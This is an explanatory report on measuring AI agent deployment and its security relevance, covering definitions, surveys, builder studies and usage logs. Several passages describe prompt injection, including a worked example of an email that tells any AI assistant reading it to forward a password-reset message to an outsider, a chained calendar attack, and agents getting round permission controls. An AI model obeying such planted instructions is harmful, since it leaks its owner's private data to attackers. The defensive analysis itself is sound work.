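# How widely AI agents are deployed and what they do that matters for security

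## What counts as a deployed agent, and what can be counted

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model uses other software to pursue a goal that someone has set. It can return text like a plain chatbot, but it can also edit files, send messages, look up customer records and move money. Most of the well-known agent products date from 2024 or later. No one has a complete count of agents, because AI companies see the traffic through their own models, firms see the agents they run themselves, and outsiders see little of either. Researchers therefore work from surveys, usage logs, software downloads, network observations and incident reports. Their results matter for security because an agent with access to valuable things can damage them, either by mistake or because an attacker has taken control of it.

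### An assistant that answers email

An assistant that reads its owner's email and can send replies is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and generates more text. By itself, the model can only draft a reply. The software around it, called a harness, gives it tools, which are functions the model can call to read from, analyse or change something outside itself. In this example, the assistant has three tools, which search the inbox, open a message and send mail.

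The owner types an instruction to tell anyone asking about tomorrow's meeting that Thursday works. The harness gives the model this instruction and a description of each tool. The model outputs a structured request to run the search tool with certain keywords, and the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text from which the model generates its next step. The model then requests to open a message and, after that, to send a reply. Each use of a tool is a tool call. The loop stops when the model outputs a message with no further request. The model, harness and tools together make up the agent. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, sorts tools into those for perception, reasoning and action. Of the three tools in this example, only the one that sends the reply is an action tool.

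An assistant's tools need not come from whoever built the assistant. In November 2024 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools using this standard. The MCP documentation gives the example of a travel planner with three servers, one for flights and hotels, one for weather, and one for calendar and email that includes a tool for sending mail. The application presents the tools from all three to the model together. The protocol lets the application's builder choose whether to ask the user to approve a call before it runs or to approve some calls in advance.

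Now suppose a stranger sends the owner an email that contains, below a line about an invoice, instructions for any AI assistant reading it to find the latest password-reset message and forward it to an outside address. When the assistant opens the email during ordinary work, the stranger's text enters the same stream as the owner's request, and the model may output the tool calls the stranger wanted. This is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an agent reads to make it act for an attacker. The weakness is in the models themselves, which cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones an attacker planted in an email, a web page or a calendar event, as Model Context Protocol (2026) explains on the project's blog.

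What the stranger gains depends on the assistant's tools. If the assistant cannot send anything, the injected text can at worst spoil a summary. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* recommends that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent have at most two of three similar properties in any one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. The email assistant has all three as soon as its owner switches it on. Removing one is hard because spam and private letters arrive in the same inbox, and mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on the rule, questions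 how they could be separated.

### Why tests of attacks cannot settle how much this matters

Security researchers plant instructions like the stranger's in front of an agent and record how often it follows them. If it does so in 10% of trials, that figure describes one model with one set of tools against one set of attacks. It doesn't show how many such agents are in use, whose inboxes they work in, what permissions they have, or whether a person checks each message before it goes out. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) makes the similar, more general point that testing before release establishes what agents can do under controlled conditions, but many facts about their use appear only afterwards.

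A simple product puts the missing pieces in their places:

expected harm = exposure × chance of failure or successful attack × loss

Exposure is the number of agent actions, over some period, in which something valuable could be harmed. The chance of failure or successful attack is the probability that one such action goes wrong and nobody stops it in time. For attacks, this probability depends on how often an attacker tries, how often the attempt works on the agent, and how often it gets past any supervision. A laboratory test measures only the second of these. Loss is the average damage when something goes wrong, in money or another unit that allows comparison. An agent's permissions affect both exposure and loss, because they determine which actions count as exposed and how large the loss can be.

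Agents with the same attack success rate in laboratory tests can cause very different amounts of harm in use. In this invented example, the rate is 10% throughout. If email assistants open a million messages a day and one in 100,000 carries an injection, they face ten attempts a day, of which one is expected to succeed. At $200 per successful attack, the expected harm is $200 a day. If payment agents read only 10,000 invoices a day but one in 1,000 is hostile, they also face ten attempts and one expected success. At $20,000 per success, the expected harm is a hundred times greater, even though the agents read a hundredth as many documents. If a clerk checks every payment and catches nine in ten bad ones, the expected harm falls to $2,000 a day.

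The product holds only within a class of similar actions, so the total is the sum over classes. Multiplying overall averages understates the harm when failures are concentrated where losses are large, which is where attackers have most reason to aim. For example, if one group of actions fails once in 1,000 times at a cost of $100 per failure, and an equally large group fails nine times in 1,000 at a cost of $9,900 per failure, the expected harm is $44.60 per action. Multiplying the average chance of failure (0.5%) by the average loss ($5,000) gives $25.

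Expected harm also doesn't measure how much harm can occur at once. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that nearly all of the 30 prominent agents they documented run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. As Stein points out, a flaw in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it. Shared flaws can therefore concentrate a year's worth of failures in one week, even if the long-run average stays the same.

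### Three definitions and three test cases

Exposure is the factor we can measure by counting agents, but we first have to decide what an agent is. People have disagreed about this for decades. When Willison asked for definitions on Twitter, he received 211 and sorted them into 13 groups with a language model's help. Three working definitions matter most for measurement.

Anthropic uses the widest definition of an agent, "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions", such as running code or calling another company's software. This definition suits a company that sees little beyond individual tool calls. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent slightly more narrowly, as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop has a stopping condition, and the goal may come from a person or another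 model.

Staufer and colleagues set thresholds that a whole product must meet to count as an agent. It must be able to do most of a task without its user, though the user may still make the critical decisions. It must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own toward a high-level goal, have write access to a computer and a choice of tools, and handle loosely worded instructions across related tasks. It must also be publicly available, suited to general-purpose use, and show some sign of importance, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion. They found 95 candidates, of which 30 met the criteria. A public directory they consulted lists over 600 "agentic" systems and products.

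Three ordinary systems are useful for testing a definition of "deployed agent": a chatbot that can search the web, a fixed workflow in which a model labels each support email and conventional code does the rest, and a coding agent that edits files and runs tests until they pass.

| System | Tools that take actions (Anthropic) | Tools in a loop (Willison) | Product thresholds (Staufer and colleagues) |
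|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with web search | Agent, if a search counts as an action | Agent, if it can search again after reading the results | Not an agent: no write access |
| Fixed workflow with one model step | Not an agent, unless the model itself calls a tool | Not an agent: no loop | Not an agent: the model chooses no tools |
| Coding agent | Agent | Agent | Included if it can also do general work (Claude Code), excluded if it only codes (GitHub Copilot) |

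Only coding agents come close to meeting every definition, and even then the thresholds include some and exclude others. That is reasonable for an index of general-purpose products, but it makes the index a bad basis for estimating how much code agents write.

Workflows are hard to classify. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the order of steps, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps, but calls both "agentic systems". Many businesses would call either one an agent. Workflows can also be exploited, for example when code automatically pays a refund if the model assigns the label "refund due". A customer who can persuade the model to assign that label gets the money.

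Some definitions are looser. In October 2025, OpenAI told journalists that an agent is "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user" (Willison, 2025). Willison suspects that large companies answering questions about their "agent strategy" often have replacements for human staff in mind. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) asked builders how many systems they worked on that they would personally call agents, agentic or assistants. Because respondents used their own definitions, its totals are not directly comparable with counts that apply a fixed rule.

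For security, the most useful definition of an agent is broad: a language model system that uses tools, usually in a loop, to pursue a goal it has been given. Requiring more autonomy would exclude closely supervised systems that can still leak a file. Autonomy is better recorded separately because, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues, developers can choose how much autonomy to allow a system of a given ability.

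### Units of counting

Even with a fixed definition, there is no single correct count of agents, because one can count products, users, sessions or tool calls. For example, a company may run one product for 5,000 employees, who start 20,000 sessions a day. Those sessions may contain half a million tool calls.

| Unit | Good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | How far adoption has spread across the economy | A firm with one trial counts as much as a firm with thousands of agents |
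| Products | Comparing features, safeguards and developers | Says nothing about volume of use |
| Users | How many people rely on agents | An occasional user equals a constant one, and agents that run unattended may have no user to count |
| Sessions | Seeing which tools and data come together in one stretch of work | Outsiders rarely have the records, and often the model's provider cannot reconstruct them |
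| Tool calls | Closest to exposure, since harm happens through actions | Long jobs dominate, and each call appears without its context |
| Tokens (the units of text that models read and write) | Overall volume, comparable across uses | Reading a long report uses many tokens and changes nothing; deleting a database uses few |
| Tool downloads | Early, public signs of what people want agents to do | Nobody sees whether the tool ever runs, and automated installations inflate the count |

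Tool calls and sessions deserve the most attention because counting them can give very different results. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding product. It can't reliably link separate requests into sessions for customers who reach its models through its programming interface (API), so there it samples single tool calls. If one coding job makes 197 file edits and one email job makes three tool calls, email accounts for half of the sessions but only 1.5% of the tool calls. Anthropic acknowledges that sampling tool calls tilts its sample towards long software jobs, and that the sample reflects the volume of agent activity, which can differ a good deal from the spread of uses.

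The advantage of downloads is that they give an early signal. An unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2024. Stein notes that Anthropic and OpenAI did not build calendar tools into their own chat products until April and August 2025, respectively.

### From prototype to production

A count also depends on how finished a system must be to qualify. Pan and colleagues gave their respondents a useful set of five stages. A prototype is an early working version. A system in development is still being built or tested by engineers, and nobody outside the team uses it yet. A pilot serves a controlled group of users, a system in active production serves its intended users in live operation, and a retired system is no longer in service. Respondents could also answer that a system was a research artefact never meant for deployment, or that its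 status was unclear.

Pan and colleagues count both pilots and production systems as "deployed", for a total of 86. This count doesn't give a reliable deployment rate, because every question was optional and only 111 of the 306 valid responses gave the system's stage. The 86 systems are 28% of all valid responses but 77% of those that gave a stage. Neither figure describes agents in general, because the sample came from agent-building events, an online course and professional networks.

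Whether to count pilots depends on the purpose. A measure of whether agents have become part of normal business should count only production deployments, but a security assessment should include pilots too, since a pilot that works on real inboxes can leak real mail. Logs don't always allow this distinction. Anthropic cannot separate live use from tests in its API traffic, and believes that several of the riskiest-looking groups of actions are security evaluations.

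### Four questions for a security-relevant task

Most agent actions could not do much harm, so a measure of exposure should count only those that could. A task is security-relevant if an error, a hijacked agent or a malicious user could expose something valuable to the wrong people (a loss of confidentiality), corrupt it (a loss of integrity) or keep it from people who need it (a loss of availability). Whether a task meets this standard depends on the answers to four questions.

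1. What can the agent read?
2. What can it change, including what it can send to others?
3. Can someone undo the change?
4. Can outsiders put text in front of it?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a similar list. A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with an open world of outside parties. If a server supplies no hints, the default for each is the riskiest answer. Unlike the questions above, the hints don't cover private data, though proposals open in March 2026 aimed to add this. A server can also falsely label a tool read-only when it deletes files, so MCP advises developers who need a guarantee to rely on network controls or sandboxing (confining the agent to a sealed-off environment).

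According to the same blog post, whether a tool for searching email is dangerous depends on what else the session contains. The questions therefore apply to an agent together with all its tools and data. Researchers have shown why with an attack that chained a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. The calendar server alone could not have sent anything to the attacker.

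The answers for the email assistant are nearly the worst possible. It reads everything in the inbox, including password resets, and can send mail in its owner's name. Nobody can reliably recall a sent message, and Anthropic uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Anyone who knows the address can send the assistant text to read.

Builders can improve these answers by removing tools. Six of the 20 deployment teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed restrict their agents to reading. One agent investigates outages, writes a report and proposes a plan, which engineers carry out. Restricting agents to reading mostly settles the second and third questions but not the first. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of the deployed systems retrieve confidential or sensitive data, although fewer than 30 respondents answered that part. A read-only agent that can fetch any web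 page can still leak a secret to an attacker by including it in the address it requests.

The fourth question separates attacks by outsiders from other risks. An agent that answers staff questions from an internal database containing no text from customers or the web gives outsiders no way to attack it. It can still show one employee's salary to another, either by mistake or because the colleague worded a request to get it.

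## Asking organisations and the teams that build agents

Consultancies have repeatedly asked organisations in 2026 whether they use agents, and the reported share that do ranges from about 10% to over 60%. Much of the spread comes from which organisations they ask, what counts as using agents, and whether small organisations are given the same weight as large ones. Surveys of the engineers who build agents reach far fewer people, but they can cover what the agents are allowed to do.

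### What "scaling" and "deploying" mean

In May and June 2026, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Of the 595 respondents at organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% in 2025. Among the 1,035 respondents at smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

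McKinsey defined an agent for respondents as a system built on a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) that acts in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. This fairly demanding definition includes a coding agent but excludes a fixed workflow in which a model only labels emails.

"Scaling" is much vaguer. Respondents could answer that they were not using agents, experimenting, piloting or scaling, and scaling in one business function was enough to count. A company whose IT department has rolled out one agent therefore counts the same as a company with agents in every department. When McKinsey asked about each function separately, only about 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT, the most common function.

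The share of organisations that "use agents" depends heavily on the cut-off. At the large organisations, another 17% of respondents reported piloting agents and 16% reported experimenting with them. Adding these to the 40% would give 73%.

A widely repeated figure from another consultancy, KPMG, has this problem. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* for the third quarter of 2026 puts agent adoption at 62% of organisations, up from 53% a quarter earlier. KPMG describes the 62% in one place as executives "reporting deployment of AI agents" and in another as organisations "currently building, testing, or deploying AI agents", which would include a firm that has only a prototype.

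KPMG separated these stages in an earlier wave of the survey, reported by the trade publication CIO Dive. About a third of organisations had fully deployed agents, 57% were piloting them and 10% were exploring the possibility, so about 90% were either deploying or piloting. If the 62% includes every firm that is building or testing agents, activity at large American companies has fallen by almost a third since then, which is hard to believe. Perhaps the executives answered a question about deployment and KPMG summarised it loosely. Either way, the 62% is a poor basis for any claim about agents in live operation.

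KPMG's deployment figure also varied widely during 2025, from 11% in the first quarter to about a third in the second, 42% in the third and 26% in the fourth. KPMG wrote that the last figure "does not reflect the reality KPMG is observing among leading enterprises". The fourth-quarter survey had 130 respondents. If the third-quarter survey was as large, and both used random samples, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 11 points between them. The figure fell by 16 points, so something else probably changed, such as who answered or how strictly they interpreted "deployed". Similar changes could also have raised the figure in earlier quarters, so the rises are no more reliable than the fall.

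The latest rise, from 53% to 62%, may be smaller than it looks for a similar reason. KPMG's *Quarterly AI Pulse Survey* (2026) drew its spring figures from 204 leaders at US organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more. If the September wave was about the same size, the margin of error on the difference is roughly ten points, which is larger than the nine-point rise.

To account for changing respondents, McKinsey repeated its year-on-year comparison of AI's effect on jobs with only the 552 people who answered in both 2025 and 2026. The results matched those of the full sample. The same check on the agent question would show how much of the increase from 27% to 40% comes from organisations that changed what they do.

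Stricter wording gives lower figures. In Deloitte's 2026 poll of 501 leaders, about 15% reported coordinated use of agents at scale. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, found that only about 10% let agents make decisions across several business functions without approval. Tata's question is the most useful so far for security because it concerns what agents have authority to do. But it doesn't distinguish between kinds of decisions, so an agent that reorders printer paper could count the same as one that approves loans.

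### Counting firms or counting workers

Even with perfect wording, "what share of organisations use agents?" has more than one answer, because most firms are small and most people work for large ones. Suppose that large firms are 2% of all firms and employ half of all workers. These two weights are assumed, to keep the arithmetic simple. With McKinsey's rates of 40% for large firms and 22% for small ones, the results are:

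share of firms = 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 22% ≈ 22%

share of employment = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 22% = 31%

The first result is almost identical to the rate for small firms. If every large firm began scaling agents, the first result would rise by just over one point and the second by 30.

The assumed weights are close to the actual US figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve (Allen, 2026), reports that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms and 56.2% of employment. With those weights, the example gives 22% of firms and 32% of employment. These results don't estimate US adoption, because McKinsey surveys organisations worldwide and divides them by revenue. Its smaller organisations are also unlikely to resemble the typical US firm, since about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees.

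McKinsey weights each response by the respondent's country's share of world GDP, which corrects for uneven numbers of responses across countries but not for firm size. About 36% of its respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. A plain average over respondents would be about 28%, which describes neither firms nor workers. The separate figures for large and small organisations are more useful than any combined figure.

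An employment-weighted rate is also easy to misread, because it gives the share of workers whose employer uses the technology, not the share who use it themselves. It is probably a better guide to exposure than a plain count of firms, because large employers tend to have more systems and records. But it is still a rough guide, since a payments company with 50 staff could easily run more consequential agent actions in a day than a supermarket chain with 50,000.

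### What official statistics add

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has a sample of about 1.2 million firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a special supplement to that survey, collected between November 2025 and early 2026. It reports that 18% of firms used AI in some business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. This gap is wider than the one in the worked example.

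About 117,000 businesses answered the supplement, hundreds of times as many as in KPMG's panel, and the sample represents businesses of every size. But only about one in ten of the businesses the Bureau approached responded, and if AI users were more willing to answer than others, the estimate is too high.

The larger problem is that these figures cover AI in general. The Bureau's original question listed "virtual agents" as one example of AI, alongside machine learning, natural language processing and voice recognition. A firm that answered yes might have had an agent that issues refunds or a program that transcribes meetings. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. That is at most an upper limit on the share that used agents, and it can differ from McKinsey's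 40% without either figure being wrong.

The Bureau's survey also clearly shows how much wording matters. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use "in any of its business functions", which includes marketing, accounts and other office work. Allen reports that adoption had risen by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September, which implies a level of just under 10%. By the end of December, under the new wording, it was about 18%. In manufacturing, the reported rate rose by 159% when the wording changed. Some firms did take up AI in those months, but not enough to explain that jump. Most manufacturers that used AI had presumably been using it in the office and not on the production line.

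Allen compares this survey with two others from late 2025. The Real-Time Population Survey questions individuals, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty questions business executives.

| Survey | What the figure measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
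| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

All four figures could be correct. Allen thinks that most of the variation comes from differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis, and a smaller part from wording and who answers. In the last surveys of 2025, about 10–11% of the Census Bureau's respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. Senior leaders may also feel pressure to report that they use AI, because it makes the firm look efficient. Consultancies' surveys of executives call for caution because the same pressure applies and readers often cannot see the questionnaire.

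Managers can also miss what their staff are doing. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some of the firms where workers used AI had not formally adopted it. An employee who connects an agent to a work inbox without telling anyone creates the same risk as an official deployment, but management would not know to report it.

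In March 2026 the Census Bureau asked workers directly about 11 ways of using AI at work, and about 55% had used it for at least one, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026). The most common uses were looking for information or technical help (37%), writing (32%) and generating ideas (32%). A chatbot without action tools can do all three. The survey did not establish how many workers used a chatbot and how many used an agent, but the answers suggest that far fewer workers use agents that can change things than use AI in general.

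Surveys of narrower groups can cover particular dangers. VentureBeat's covers unreviewed changes to production systems, and financial regulators ask about dangers at the firms they supervise. To learn what agents may do across many kinds of business, it is better to ask the people who build them.

### Asking the builders

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and ran a 47-question online survey between April and November 2025. The survey produced the 306 responses and 86 deployed systems already mentioned. Of the 20 systems in the interviews, 14 were in production and six in pilots. The researchers began with teams they knew at large technology companies, then looked for teams in a range of industries, company sizes and regions. Two to five researchers spoke to each team for 30 to 90 minutes, and at least three independently labelled the themes in the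 notes.

Survey respondents who worked on several agents had to choose one to describe. The instructions suggested either the system they knew best or the one closest to production with the most users. This is a sensible way to learn about live systems, but it is another reason not to use the survey to estimate how many projects reach production.

The number of answers also falls quickly as the questions become more detailed. All of these results are for deployed systems:

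| Topic | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Field of use (several allowed) | 69 | Technology 48%, finance and banking 44%, corporate services 42% |
| Main users | 67 | Employees 52%, outside customers 40%, other software 8% |
| Steps before user input | 60 | Four or fewer 47%, ten or fewer 68% |
| Checks on output (several allowed) | 31 | Human review 74%, another model as judge 52% |
| Data the agent takes in (several allowed) | 27–29 | Databases 90%, live user input 66% |
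| Top priority in development | 29 | Technical performance 38%, compliance and user trust 17%, transparency and governance 3% |

The systems span 26 fields. In the interviews, one agent prepares requests for insurance approval on behalf of clinicians, another moves old code to a newer version of a data-processing system, and others handle human resources tasks or diagnose outages. Of the 35 respondents who gave a number of users, 43% reported hundreds and 26% reported between tens of thousands and more than a million a day.

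Several teams told the researchers that they release agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less harm and someone is available to correct them. This helps more with reliability than with prompt injection, because an agent that only employees can instruct may still read customers' emails or outside web pages. The survey's categories of user don't show whether an agent reads such content.

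### Ten steps before a person intervenes

The study's best-known result is that 68% of deployed agents can run at most ten steps before a person must intervene. Respondents reported how many steps or cycles "can execute autonomously until user input is required", so the figure describes a design limit. It doesn't show how many steps the agents usually take or whether anyone examines them.

User input is also a broad category. It includes an engineer approving a change and a customer typing the next question after the agent has finished. In the questionnaire, the "user" could also be another piece of software, as it is for about 8% of the systems. A random sample of 60 answers would give the 68% a margin of error of about 12 points either way, but this sample wasn't random.

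A low limit on steps gives little protection by itself. The attack on the email assistant needs only four tool calls: open the stranger's message, search for the reset email, open that email, and forward it. If a step is one tool call, the attack fits within even the most restrictive answer in the survey. A rule that a person must approve every outgoing message would stop it.

The 74% for human review comes from a question about which methods give builders confidence that their system's output is good. Respondents could qualify by having experts review answers or by having people try to break the system before release. In some of the interviewed teams a person does approve each action, as with the outage agent, but the 74% doesn't measure how common this is.

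Pan and colleagues found longer runs more often when they included prototypes and research systems. They conclude that teams reduce autonomy on purpose as they approach deployment, to control cost, delay and the spread of errors. The interviews support this. But they compared different systems at one time, so another possible explanation is that systems designed with less autonomy are more likely to reach deployment.

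### Security by leaving things out

Builders mostly secure their agents by limiting what the agents can do. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, people had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. The insurance agent, for instance, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't change their order. Only one team lets its agent explore without such constraints, and that agent runs in a sandbox with strict automatic checks.

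Besides the six teams that restrict agents to reading, three run them in sandboxes or simulated environments. The code-migration agent writes and tests its changes in a copy of the real system, and the changes are applied to the real system only after software has verified them. That should catch most broken code, but malicious code that passes the tests is harder to catch.

Another team put a layer of its own functions between the agent and the production tools. The agent can call only those functions, which hide how the tools work inside. A different team gives its agent the same permissions as the employee using it. This is meant to stop the employee from reaching forbidden records through the agent, but the team reported that agents can get around the controls when tools and documents have conflicting permissions. An attacker who hijacks such an agent can still do everything the employee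 is allowed to do.

These groups include at most 11 of the 20 teams, and fewer if any team appears in more than one. Interviewed builders said they put quality and correctness ahead of security, which they considered implicitly handled by the design. For privacy, they relied on contracts that forbid model providers to train on users' data. Such a contract is useful for medical records, but it doesn't stop an agent from sending a record to the wrong person.

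Pan and colleagues also cite their survey as evidence that security is a secondary concern, but it is weaker evidence than their interviews. Respondents ranked five broad categories by importance and could not rank security by itself. "Security and adversarial robustness" was one item within "System Integration and Validation", along with testing and connections to old software, while privacy came under "Compliance and User Trust". The sample is also small. With 29 answers, the 38% who put technical performance first are 11 people, and the 3% who chose transparency and governance are one person.

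### How far the results carry

The study's interviews and survey sometimes give different results. Only three of the 20 interviewed teams built their agents with an outside framework (a ready-made software kit for agents), compared with 61% of the survey respondents with deployed systems. Framework use matters for security because a popular framework can spread a flaw, just as a popular model can. The interviews alone would make this danger look small. They lean towards established companies that can afford to write their own software, while the survey leans towards people who attend agent-building events or follow the researchers online.

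Companies' policies also affected who could take part, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. A firm whose agent had recently failed in an embarrassing way would have had good reason to decline. If such firms did decline, the study makes deployed agents look more careful than they are.

Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence of how builders approach deployment "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates", and describe their subject as the leading edge of practice. It is therefore reasonable to cite the study as evidence that teams use read-only tools and sandboxes, and for their reasons, but not as evidence that 68% of the world's agents stop after ten steps.

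The survey may also be out of date. Ten of the interviewed teams said their agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, and newer models have since replaced all three. Teams kept the number of steps low partly because agents became unreliable on complex tasks. That reason weakens as models improve, so the limits teams set in 2025 may have loosened by now. Pan and colleagues are working on direct audits of deployed systems, which would show what agents do without relying on their builders' descriptions.

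## Reading usage logs from AI companies

Companies that run agents can study how customers use them through server logs, which record every request. This avoids relying on vague survey questions or on managers who don't know what their staff do. These records also include private emails and source code, so companies have found ways to count what is in the logs without researchers reading them. OpenAI published a large study of this kind in June 2026. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, a browser with a built-in agent and a separate general-purpose agent, has published two.

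### Counting requests without reading them

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's Codex agent in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, using random samples of 0.1%, 3% or 4% of users for different analyses. Because one person's requests tend to resemble each other, they calculated margins of error by resampling whole users rather than single requests.

Next, a language model reads each request and picks a label from a fixed list, such as "Bug Fixing" or "Scheduling". The researchers see only the totals. Perplexity adds more privacy by giving its classifier a rewritten description of what the user wanted, along with context such as the website, instead of the user's own words (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025, *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*). The study's researchers built their list of labels by using software to group similar queries, then merging and splitting the groups by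 hand. When too many queries ended up under "Other", they looked for groups they had missed.

Small totals can still identify people, so OpenAI published a job title only if it appeared in at least two outside organisations or among its own staff. Rules like this can hide rare uses, and a rare use may matter more for security than thousands of common ones.

The last step is to check the labels against something more reliable. Johnston and colleagues used a classifier to sort users into types, such as developers, and compared its labels for a small group of OpenAI employees with their official job titles. It labelled over 90% of the engineers as developers and over 90% of the sales staff as general knowledge workers. Perplexity's researchers tested their classifier on 1,000 queries with reference labels. It matched those labels 89% of the time on the broad topic and 81% on the specific task.

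Agreement of 81% is good enough to show that people often ask for help with documents. It is much less reassuring for rare tasks, because a few errors among the common ones can swamp the real cases:

observed share = true share × share of real cases caught + remaining share × share wrongly labelled

Suppose 0.1% of queries are requests for an agent to send an email. If the classifier correctly labels 90% of these and wrongly applies the label to 0.5% of all other queries, the observed share is 0.59%, almost six times the true share. A random test set of 1,000 queries would contain only about one real case, too few to estimate this error well.

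### Who uses Codex

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 as a coding agent that people controlled by typing commands. The company has since added other ways to use Codex, and people now also have it work on documents, analyse data and handle messages. Johnston and colleagues compare three groups of users: individuals on personal plans, members of organisations on business plans, and OpenAI's own workers.

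Weekly users of Codex grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. Growth was fastest among people who mainly use it for something other than software development. OpenAI released desktop apps and opened Codex to its free plan during the period covered by the growth charts, so some of the increase is probably due to easier access.

The way users were labeled complicates the finding of faster growth among non-developers. The researchers gave each user one label, based on activity in the 30 days before June 11, and applied it to earlier months. Someone who wrote code in the autumn and now writes memos therefore counts as a non-developer throughout. People who had stopped using Codex by mid-May would have no label, and if the charts leave them out, growth looks steeper than it was.

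Developers are still the majority of users outside OpenAI. The study's detailed developer types add up to about two-thirds of organisational users and just under three-fifths of individual users. The next largest types include students and academics among individual users (7%) and product or project managers among organisational users (7%).

### Users and tokens give different answers

How far people have moved from chatbots to agents depends heavily on whether you count users or output tokens (text generated by the models). The table covers people who used ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days to June 11, 2026, and the output tokens from both products.

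| Population | Share of users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational users | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI workers | Almost all | 99.8% |

Among individuals, Codex is a niche product by users and a substantial one by volume. The two columns imply that Codex users generate far more text than everyone else:

individual users: (16.5% ÷ 1%) ÷ (83.5% ÷ 99%) ≈ 20 times as much per person

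organisational users: (63.3% ÷ 17.3%) ÷ (36.7% ÷ 82.7%) ≈ 8 times as much per person

These are minimum ratios, because Codex users generate text in ChatGPT too.

Averages can hide the same concentration. The average engineer in an outside organisation generates 26.8% of their tokens in Codex, but Codex accounts for 88.3% of all those engineers' tokens combined. For legal staff, the figures are 1.9% and 17.6%. A single heavy user can create such a gap. If nine engineers each generated one unit of text in ChatGPT and a tenth generated 91 units in Codex, the average engineer's Codex share would be 10%, but Codex would produce 91% of the text.

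For security, the share of users better indicates how many people have let an agent work on their files, while the share of tokens better indicates how much work the agent does there. Neither measures how many actions the agent takes.

Product names are also a poor guide to what counts as an agent. In the week before June 11, 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one external tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. (A turn is one request and everything the system does in response.) By this measure, about 40% of Codex turns were plain conversation. If ChatGPT handles more than about 2.8 times as many turns as Codex, which seems likely given how few individuals use Codex, then most of the two products' turns with tools take place in ChatGPT. A count of Codex users therefore misses a lot of tool use, although many of the ChatGPT turns may only search the web, so this doesn't make ChatGPT the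 more dangerous product.

### What people hand over to Codex

In all three populations, most of the common tasks are software work, including writing, understanding and testing code, managing applications and "engineering operations". OpenAI's workers also use Codex more for research and business functions such as recruiting and sales.

Engineering operations deserve the most attention because mistakes in them can take a service offline or expose its passwords. The category includes merging code, releasing software, running scheduled jobs, investigating failures in live systems, and setting up environments and their credentials. But the labels combine safe and risky versions of the same work. "Environment Configuration" covers both a programmer's laptop and the servers that customers depend on, and "Message Drafting" covers both writing an email and sending it. The totals therefore don't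 measure how often Codex did the riskier version.

A more basic problem with using these labels for security is that the classifier goes by the outcome the user requested, not the tools Codex used along the way. If a user asks for a bug fix and a hidden instruction in the code makes the agent upload a password, the request still counts as "Bug Fixing". OpenAI's servers may well hold a record of the upload, but this kind of analysis wouldn't find it.

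### Longer tasks and more agents at once

People also ask Codex for bigger pieces of work than they used to. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. The share who sent at least one estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

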